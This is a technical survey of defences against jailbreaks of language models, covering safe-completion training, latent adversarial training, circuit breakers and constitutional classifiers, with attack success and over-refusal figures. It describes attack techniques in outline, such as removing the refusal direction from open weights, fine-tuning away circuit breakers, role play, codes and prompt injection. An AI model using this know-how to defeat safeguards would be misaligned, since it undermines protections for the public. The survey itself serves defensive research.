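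A model trained only to comply or refuse has just those two options, even if it knows the policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with two prompts given to OpenAI's o3. Both ask for the same details about igniting a firework material from a distance, but one is worded like an engineering specification and the other asks how to do it. The model answered the first in full and refused the second outright, although the answer would be equally dangerous in either case.

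For GPT-5, OpenAI instead trained the model to write the most helpful answer the policy allows. The first stage resembles deliberative alignment, but the model learns to choose among three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives. Yuan and colleagues also rewrote the policy on crime so that the decision depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than on whether the user is seeking instructions. For example, the model may describe commonly known methods of car theft in broad terms, but it should refuse even that if the user states an intention to do harm.

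In reinforcement learning, one model scores the answer's safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$R = h \cdot s.$$

Helpfulness here includes offering useful alternatives. Suppose someone asks how thieves get into a certain type of car, and the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
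| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| General overview and advice on protecting the car | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| The same, with one detail too many | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The reward strongly favours the overview over both a dangerous answer and a bare refusal. However, the last row shows that a slightly unsafe answer can earn more than a safe one if it is sufficiently more helpful, because the two scores multiply. The safety scorer has to penalize small violations heavily enough to prevent this.

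Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they learned refusals or safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. The version trained on safe completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise. Its answers were also more helpful, especially on openly malicious prompts, where they averaged more than 1 point higher on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1, so much of this difference probably came from the explanations and alternatives that the model offered instead.

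Human reviewers, who did not see the policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. These helpfulness ratings do not give a false-positive rate, but the automated grader found the safe-completion model slightly more helpful on clearly harmless prompts.

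The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, although the two products differ in much more than safety training. In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers to malicious prompts about crime slightly more often. Yuan and colleagues think these were mostly minor violations. A multiplied reward would encourage this kind of error, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was the cause. Prompts from ordinary traffic are also a poor test of how the method would do against an adaptive attack.

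*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain their refusals and suggest safer alternatives. It keeps the refusal boundary firm and changes only what the model says when it refuses.

### Rewards for safe reasoning

A model that reasons about a dangerous request can write something dangerous in its reasoning. Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026), in *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*, gave OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b plain harmful requests. A grader judged 54.75% of its reasoning unsafe, but none of its final answers. This matters whenever users can read the reasoning, as they can with any open-weight model.

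Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, therefore reward the reasoning as well as the answer. After a short round of fine-tuning on 100 prompts, reinforcement learning uses four scores for each harmful request:

- whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety;
- whether the reasoning and answer are both free of harmful content;
- whether the answer agrees with the reasoning;
- whether the answer offers useful, safe advice.

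Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but the safety rewards are scores that GPT-4o assigns using a written guide. Another model writes most of the guides, each for a specific request. The scoring is automatic, but GPT-4o can make mistakes like any other grader. Only the mathematics and programming tasks that the researchers mix into the training have mechanical checks, such as running the program.

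Those tasks are there to prevent safety training from making the model worse at reasoning. Let $g_s$ be the gradient for safety and $g_r$ the gradient for the reasoning tasks. If the two conflict, so that $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle < 0$, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

For example, with $g_r = (1,0)$ and $g_s = (-2,3)$, the corrected gradient is $(0,3)$. The correction is guaranteed to protect reasoning only when the update is very small. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on five tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%. But the correction recovered little of the loss on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where the score fell from 39.8% to 33.7% with the correction and to 32.5% without it.

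The same model shows how easily safety training creates false positives:

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Safe answers on two attack tests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| After SAVeR², without harmless requests that look harmful | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| After SAVeR², with such requests | 96.1% | 22.3% |

The safety scores in the main comparison with other methods match those of the model in the middle row, which refuses nearly half of the harmless test requests. The model in the last row is much more usable but still refuses almost five times as many of them as the original model.

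Sun and colleagues also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The share of safe final answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the score for safe reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The method can evidently work on a large model, although more than a quarter of the reasoning still failed the safety test.

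### Practising on trick questions

Many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request as an innocent one. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models could learn to recognise such disguises from misleading questions, mostly unrelated to safety. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A careless answer is to walk because the distance is short, but the car has to be there to be washed.

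Researchers collected 72,000 trick questions from posts on Ruozhiba, a Chinese online community, and used them to train three models with a form of on-policy distillation. The teacher was a fixed copy of the same model, and only the teacher saw a note explaining the trick. The researchers then fine-tuned the student on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,500 harmless but sensitive ones.

Training on trick questions before the safety examples reduced attack success rates by an average of 12 percentage points across three models and three tests, compared with training on the safety examples alone. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by 0.8 to 2 points, to between 8% and 9%. Both versions recognised the subject of a disguised request equally often, but the version trained on trick questions applied a safety rule before it began planning a harmful answer 14 to 16 points more often.

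The gain was smaller on top of a stronger safety method. The average attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 15.05%, and refusals of harmless prompts fell from 4.15% to 3.07%. Results got worse for two of the nine combinations of model and test. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once, so an average change of this size could be partly due to chance. They also changed both the data and the training method, so it isn't clear whether other questions would have worked nearly as well as trick questions.

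### How close a refusing model is to complying

Most of these tests record what a model answered. They don't show how likely it was to answer differently. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measure this directly. Let $J(x,y)$ be 1 if a grader judges continuation $y$ of prompt $x$ harmful, and 0 otherwise. The harmful reachability of the prompt is the total probability of all harmful continuations of length $L$:

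$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y_{1:L}\,:\,J(x,\,y_{1:L})=1} p(y_{1:L}\mid x).$$

Suppose a model starts its answer with "I" 70% of the time and then always refuses. The other 30% of the time it starts with "Sure", and 90% of those answers are harmful. A tester who always takes the most probable token will see only refusals, but the harmful reachability is $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$.

There are too many continuations to check, so Kapoor and colleagues follow only the two most probable tokens at each of eight steps, which leaves at most $2^8 = 256$ continuations. They drop the rest without rescaling the probabilities, so if the grader is right, the result is a lower bound.

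They tested four open-weight models on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, first as written and then with 18 known jailbreaks. The last two columns concern the jailbreaks:

| Model | Plain requests: attack success rate | Plain requests: reachability | Any of 18 jailbreaks succeeds | Highest reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
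| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |

All four models refused every plain request when the most probable token was chosen at each step, but harmful continuations were about 100 times as likely for Mistral as for Llama. A user might get a harmful answer from Mistral without a jailbreak by asking several times with ordinary random sampling.

Llama and the two Qwen models had almost identical low scores on plain requests, but the Qwen models did worst once the researchers added jailbreaks. Such a score doesn't show that a model is robust, so reachability has to be measured on the prompts an attacker would use. Across 540 combinations of request and jailbreak, the rank correlation between reachability and the share of 100 sampled answers that were harmful ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the model. Eight tokens are therefore enough to tell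 quite a lot about the full answer, which fits the finding that refusals are decided early.

The short horizon would underrate a model trained to recover from a bad start, since a harmful opening counts against the model even if it refuses in the next sentence. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can rarely use it on a closed model.

### Signs that refusal training has gone wrong

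Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of requests. But it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, so it had apparently learned to refuse the format itself. Models can learn to react to single words in the same way. Testers can detect this by putting harmless requests into the formats of known jailbreaks, and by asking for the same dangerous information in both suspicious and neutral wording. A model that judges content should answer the harmless requests and respond the same way to both wordings of the dangerous one.

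Resisting role play also did not protect Claude from other kinds of attack, at least one of which worked on every request in the main test. How well a model resists attacks that resemble its training data is a poor guide to how well it resists others. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on their 5,000 safety examples alone, the success rate of attacks against it fell from 59.4% to 37.8% on one jailbreak test but stayed at 83% on another. A developer who ran only the first test would have thought the training worked. The best precaution is to keep whole classes of attack out of training and use them only for testing, because new wordings of a familiar attack are too easy a test.

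Another warning sign is lost usefulness. Zhou and colleagues gave four open-weight reasoning models plain harmful requests and, separately, harmless ones from a test of excessive refusal:

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 14B | 50.25% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama, 8B | 40.75% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3, 8B | 1.0% | 49.6% |
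| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 16.2% |

The two safer models refused far more harmless requests, so there seems to be a trade-off. But gpt-oss-20b gave no unsafe answers and refused only a third as many harmless requests as the Qwen3 model. A developer whose model refuses half of harmless requests can't assume that safety requires so many refusals.

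## Training a model's internal activations to resist attack

A model that refuses every jailbreak in its training data may still comply with a new one. Nobody can list every possible wording of a jailbreak in advance, and finding even one by computer is slow. One standard automated search makes 256,000 queries to find 20 tokens that get a model to answer a single request, according to figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025).

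Training on activations could avoid the problem if many different attacks push a model into similar internal states. A request for instructions on forging a ticket might be written in English, in Welsh or as part of a short story, but the model presumably has to represent much the same information to answer it. A developer could then train the model to behave well in those states, whatever wording led to them.

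### The refusal direction

The activations at one place in a model are a list of several thousand numbers, which one can picture as the coordinates of a point in a space with as many dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model's activations, they found a single direction that largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". They also found that the odd-looking text produced by automated jailbreak searches suppresses this direction, which is some evidence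 that different attacks can have the same internal effect.

This makes refusal fragile in open-weight models. Someone with the weights can edit them so that the model no longer uses the refusal direction, without further training or examples of harmful answers. The edit leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact. Konig and colleagues used a similar change to disable most refusals in Llama and Qwen.

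*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. It compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes and replies to questions that lack necessary information. Their directions differed considerably, and most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal.

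A model's activations may also represent harm separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which signs that a request was harmful persisted in the activations after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. A defense that responds to these signs might therefore still work when refusal has failed.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training attacks the model's activations during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed the version that later studies use for comparison. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\delta$ a change added to its activations while it processes the request, and $p_\theta(y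 \mid x, \delta)$ the probability of answer $y$ under that change. Training alternates between two problems:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \log p_\theta(h \mid x, \delta), \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, \delta^*)\big].$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the length of the change and $\epsilon$ is its maximum. The first problem is to find the change that makes the harmful answer most likely while the parameters stay fixed. The second is to adjust the parameters to make the refusal more likely with this change in place. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the attack maximises harm while the training minimises it. Without the limit $\epsilon$, the attack could force the model into states that no prompt would produce.

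Sheshadri and colleagues changed the activations at four layers of the model, limiting the change at each layer separately. In their jailbreak experiments, the attack made the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and the training did the reverse. To preserve usefulness, they penalized Llama-3-8B for changing its predictions on ordinary conversations.

The table shows their results for this model. In the last column, the model was also trained against changes to the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model.

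| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker starts the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Another model rewords the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Automated search for text to add | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement against supplied openings and automated search, but made the model more vulnerable to reworded requests. Latent adversarial training helped against all three kinds of attack, but lowered the model's general knowledge score by 2.5 points.

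The method also took fairly little computation. On Llama-2-7B, it needed nine times as much as refusal training, while R2D2, which trains on jailbreaks from an automated search, needed 6,558 times as much. However, Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method with standard attacks that they had not adapted to the defence, and they still found working jailbreaks by hand.

### Circuit breakers

In latent adversarial training, the model learns to refuse under attack. Circuit breakers instead disrupt the activations that a model would use to write a harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models on two sets of texts, one harmful and one that the model should process normally. They often included harmful answers without the requests, because a request might trigger an ordinary refusal and hide the activations they wanted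 to change. For models that already refused well, they added refusals to the second set so that training would not erase this behavior.

Let $u(z)$ be the activations of a fixed copy of the original model on text $z$, and $v(z)$ those of the model in training. For a harmful text $z_h$ and a harmless text $z_b$, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{break}} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{u(z_h)\cdot v(z_h)}{\lVert u(z_h)\rVert_2\,\lVert v(z_h)\rVert_2}\right), \qquad L_{\text{keep}} = \lVert u(z_b) - v(z_b)\rVert_2.$$

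The fraction is the cosine similarity between the old and new activations. Training lowers it until the two are at right angles, and the maximum with zero removes any reward for going further. The second loss is the distance that the activations on harmless text have moved. At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$L = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{break}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{keep}},$$

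where $\alpha$ is a constant. Training therefore starts by concentrating on the harmful text and ends by giving both losses equal weight.

An invented example with only two activations and $\alpha = 1$ shows the calculation. The harmful text gives instructions for forging a ticket, and the harmless text describes how to buy one.

| | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations on the forging instructions | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (4, −3) |
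| Cosine similarity to the original | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Activations on the buying advice | (2, 1) | (2, 1.4) | (2, 1.1) |
| Distance from the original | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weights of the two losses | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Total loss | 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

By the end of training, the activations on the forging instructions have no component in their original direction, while those on the buying advice have hardly changed. If the model starts to write forging instructions, its later layers receive activations very different from those needed to continue, and it tends to produce nonsense or a refusal.

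Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. R2D2 lowered Mistral's rate only to 31.7%, and it reduced the model's score on a conversation test from 7.6 to 6.0 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for circuit breakers. None of the attacks targeted circuit breakers specifically, though the results look especially strong because some attacks altered the model's embeddings or activations directly.

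Circuit breakers lowered scores on standard tests of ability slightly and increased refusals of harmless requests more noticeably. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's rose from 2.0% to 3.4%.

Zou and colleagues describe the method as independent of the attack because it targets the harmful output rather than the prompt that caused it, but the developer still has to know which outputs to target. When the researchers trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model best resisted requests in its own category or similar ones. They also focused on conversations with a single request and answer, so the results show little about how well the method works against attackers who spread a request over many messages.

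### The record under stronger attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks they adapted to each one. Their attack on circuit breakers succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so grader error is unlikely to explain the result. However, they assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Circuit breakers may therefore still stop people who only copy known jailbreaks.

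Latent adversarial training was not among the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues argue that training against a fixed set of attacks fails, and that in image recognition only methods that search for new attacks throughout training have provided real robustness. Latent adversarial training also searches throughout training, so there was some reason to expect it to work better.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found that it had a different weakness. They tested versions of Llama-3-8B against five kinds of attack, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The last column of the table shows results for their defence, distributional adversarial training (DAT).

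| Attack | Original model | Latent adversarial training | Circuit breakers | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for text to add | 39% | 9% | 3% | 8% |
| Another model rewords the request | 30% | 15% | 9% | 8% |
| Many random variations of the request | 99% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Plain request, many answers sampled | 33% | 1% | 13% | 2% |
| Varied, natural-looking prompts from a generator | 98% | 94% | 92% | 32% |
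| At least one of the five succeeds | 100% | 94% | 94% | 36% |

Both older defences held up fairly well until the researchers tried the natural-looking prompts. These prompts also transferred well between models, so they did not depend on a weakness specific to one defence. Hu and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training protects a model against requests similar to those in its training set, but that a few thousand requests do not cover most of ordinary language. If they are right, training on activations reduces the need to cover every wording but does not eliminate it.

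DAT combines changes to the input embeddings with a much more varied set of training prompts. It did far better than the others, but the comparison favours it, because the same type of generator produced both its training prompts and the strongest attack in the test. A fairer test would use a type of attack that was not in its training.

The 94% figures are probably too high. Hu and colleagues used an automatic grader and counted a request as broken if any attack on it succeeded, which gave the grader many chances to make a mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared automatic graders with 6,642 human labels on answers to jailbreak attempts and found that the graders often did little better than chance. These errors inflated success rates most for attacks that sample many answers. Still, grader error seems unlikely to explain the whole jump from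 15% to 94%, since the same grader judged both attacks.

Usefulness also looked worse than in the original studies. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that Llama-3 answered 99.8% of harmless requests after latent adversarial training, but they had GPT-4 write those requests and detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. In Hu and colleagues' test, latent adversarial training lowered the model's helpfulness score on XSTest from 0.66 to 0.44, and DAT lowered it to 0.46. With circuit breakers, it scored 0.67, but Zou and colleagues had used XSTest in training, so this score is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar requests.

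O'Brien and colleagues found that anyone with the weights can also undo circuit breakers by fine-tuning. But combining circuit breakers with filtered training data helps against some other attacks.

### Latent personality alignment

Standard latent adversarial training needs thousands of harmful requests. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, replaced them with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, none of which mentions a dangerous subject. A typical statement is "I insult people." The attack searches for a change in activations that makes the model agree with the statement, and the model is trained to answer "I do not agree with this statement" despite the change. The idea is that a model's representations of good character overlap with those it uses to avoid harm, so stabilising the character representations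 should also strengthen the ones for avoiding harm.

The standard method used 4,947 harmful requests, about 75 times as many examples as the new method. It also used 165,297 ordinary prompts to restore usefulness. The new method doesn't need these prompts, and it trains in minutes on one processor.

Merzouk and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench with plain requests and five kinds of attack. On Qwen3-8B, attack success rates fell to zero or close to it. On Llama-3-8B, the method performed similarly to standard latent adversarial training, which did slightly better on some attacks. To compare the methods at equal usefulness, the researchers stopped the standard training as soon as the model's general abilities began to decline. This is reasonable, but the comparison does not show how the new method would do against a fully trained version of the old one.

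The results on Mistral-7B, which had much weaker safety training to begin with, were less impressive:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 79% | 33% |
| First automated search for text to add | 78% | 3% |
| Second automated search for text to add | 74% | 1% |
| Automatically evolved templates | 81% | 1% |
| Another model rewords the request | 73% | 25% |
| Another model explores several rewordings | 68% | 17% |

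After training, every attack succeeded less often than asking directly. An attacker can always leave out the added text, so the low success rates of the automated searches suggest that they missed the model's weak points, not that few remained. The researchers stopped after only eight training steps and did not adjust any settings for Mistral, so a better result may be possible.

Two of the five attacks searched directly against the defended model. But Merzouk and colleagues did not design an attack on the personality training itself, and they call their evaluation "only partially adaptive". The near-zero rates are therefore comparable to the early results for circuit breakers, from before anyone had tried to break that defense.

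The researchers also tested whether the model had just learned to refuse more. On 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the original Qwen model refused 53%, the new version 66%, and the version with standard latent adversarial training 99%. The new method clearly increases these refusals less than the older one, but a model that refuses two thirds of such prompts would still frustrate many security engineers and doctors.

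It is less clear that good character explains the result. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on the wrong answers, on randomly shuffled answers and on traits unrelated to safety, such as an interest in art. All of these versions could eventually reach low attack success rates, but the training severely damaged their general ability. Latent adversarial training on almost any short text can apparently stop a model from giving harmful answers, perhaps by making it worse at answering in general. The relevant statements and correct answers seem to matter mainly because they keep the model useful.

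### Target-free latent alignment

Standard latent adversarial training pushes the model towards one prepared harmful answer for each request, but real jailbreaks produce many kinds of answer, including role play, computer code and text in other languages. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the prepared answers and searches for many different changes in activations at once.

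Let $v_1, \dots, v_K$ be $K$ directions of length 1. The method adds each direction, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the activations at an early layer of the model. It then measures how far the activations at a later layer move and averages this movement over a batch of harmful requests. If $c_k$ is the average movement caused by $v_k$, the search maximises

$$\lVert C\rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(C), \qquad C = [c_1, \dots, c_K].$$

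The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how far the movements extend along separate axes. It is large when the movements are long and point in different directions. For example, two movements of length 1 have a nuclear norm of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. Averaging over requests also favours directions that affect them all similarly.

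The model is then trained to refuse harmful requests under each of these changes. On harmless requests, a KL penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the original model. Chen and colleagues used 64 directions. In a separate test, the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions protected the model as well as all 512 did, so variety seems to matter more than number.

They compared the method with four earlier methods on three models, using seven kinds of attack. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, so the figures are not attack success rates. The table gives the average score over the seven attacks, calculated from the published scores, and the share of harmless borderline requests that each model refused. DAT had the lowest average harm score of the four earlier methods on every model.

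| Model | Measure | Original | Standard latent adversarial training | DAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm score | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| | Harmless requests refused | 5.6% | 21.5% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harm score | 15.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| | Harmless requests refused | 10.0% | 38.4% | 27.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Harm score | 50.8 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
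| | Harmless requests refused | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

The new method had the lowest average harm score on all three models, and two of them refused fewer harmless requests with it than with any other defence. But all three refused harmless requests at least about twice as often as the original models did. The harmless test requests came from OR-Bench, which also supplied 1,000 of the training prompts. The two sets did not overlap, but the models might still refuse unfamiliar borderline requests more often. Scores on tests of general ability fell by 0.8 to 2.6 points.

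On Llama, nearly three quarters of the advantage over DAT came from one attack that disguises requests as computer code, so the method was only slightly better than DAT against the other six. This fits the argument for variety, since some of the learned directions made the model answer in code.

Chen and colleagues tested their defence against attacks from earlier research and did not report an attack designed to defeat it. They also did not test it against the natural-looking generated prompts that had defeated both older methods in Hu and colleagues' experiment. They acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that they train only against straight-line steps away from the model's ordinary activations, and real jailbreaks may lead to states that no such step reaches.

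## Screening prompts and answers with classifiers

Filters on prompts and answers protect only a model that its developer hosts, but the developer can replace them without retraining the model.

The early filters, from 2023, mostly targeted the odd-looking text that automated jailbreak searches produce. A perplexity test uses a language model to measure how predictable a prompt is and rejects it if its perplexity is too high. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and returns a response consistent with the majority. A few typos tend to break text that a search has tuned character by character, while an ordinary request usually survives them. Neither method checks what the prompt is about, and a jailbreak written in fluent prose usually gets past both because it has normal perplexity and still works with a few typos.

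### Building a constitutional classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters built at Anthropic that screen text based on its content. An input classifier checks the prompt, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it. Both are fine-tuned language models.

The developer first writes a constitution, which here means a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and producing them at scale. The permitted list includes common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. Without the permitted list, a classifier could score well in training by flagging anything that mentions a chemical.

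A language model then writes the training examples. Sharma and colleagues used one trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because an ordinary assistant would decline to write the forbidden examples. It wrote requests in every category and answers to them, and another model removed any refusals. They then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes all at once. Each version keeps its original label, so the classifier learns that a forbidden question is still forbidden in French or in the middle of a role play. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and added harmless requests that contractors had collected.

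The input classifier learns to block forbidden requests. It also learns to block prompts that set up a code between user and model, because the output classifier might not detect forbidden content in a coded answer.

The output classifier has to decide before the answer is finished, since users see the text as it appears. Let $t_1, \dots, t_T$ be the tokens, and let $y$ be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability $p_k$ that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. The training loss is

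$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \ell(y, p_k), \qquad \ell(y,p) = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which Sharma and colleagues included to keep training stable, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The sum penalizes wrong estimates at every position. If the estimates for an answer about forging a ticket are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.6, the system stops at the third token. Because a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer, during training the researchers gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far in the answer.

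The last step is to set the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on harmless multi-turn conversations from WildChat and by at most 5 points on the borderline requests in OR-Bench. The level of protection therefore depends on how many false positives the developer will tolerate. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved protection at the same false positive rate.

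### Two systems behind the 2025 results

The study's best-known figures come from two different systems, and it is easy to read them as describing one.

| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Main test | More than 3,000 hours of attacks by people | Automated set of jailbreaks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% |
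| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computation | High | 23.7% |

For the prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the model to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. About 183 people made a serious attempt. An answer passed if it had at least half as much relevant detail as the answers of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When the researchers required full detail, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant passed on six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues think participants got many of the passes by exploiting the grader, for instance by drawing out very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right topics.

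The test showed that classifiers can hold off skilled attackers when false positives don't matter. But the filter refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so it could not have gone into a product.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate how far partial success would get an attacker in a long project. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, roughly what the best participant achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step process is

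$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%.$$

The model is meant to be illustrative, and its assumption of independence is generous. One test question had more than 30 successful reports and another had only four, so some steps are much easier than others. An attacker could also look for the missing steps elsewhere.

The later system used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. The researchers tested it on jailbreaks whose techniques they had kept out of the training data, including some designed to get past classifiers. They had discarded prompts that failed on a model without safeguards, so the 86% figure applies to jailbreaks that worked on that model, not to typical attempts.

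The 0.38-point increase in refusals amounts to only 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says it was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of subjects, it refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. A developer who wants to cover several kinds of weapon should probably expect a rate closer to that.

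### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one. The most successful attacks used codes, role play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the model reads.

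The conditions helped the attackers. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal operation it could have patched them and investigated the accounts that kept setting them off. But a state weapons programme could spend far more than the advertised prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. The prototype's clean record had apparently depended at least partly on its strictness, which also made it unusable.

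### Reading the answer together with the question

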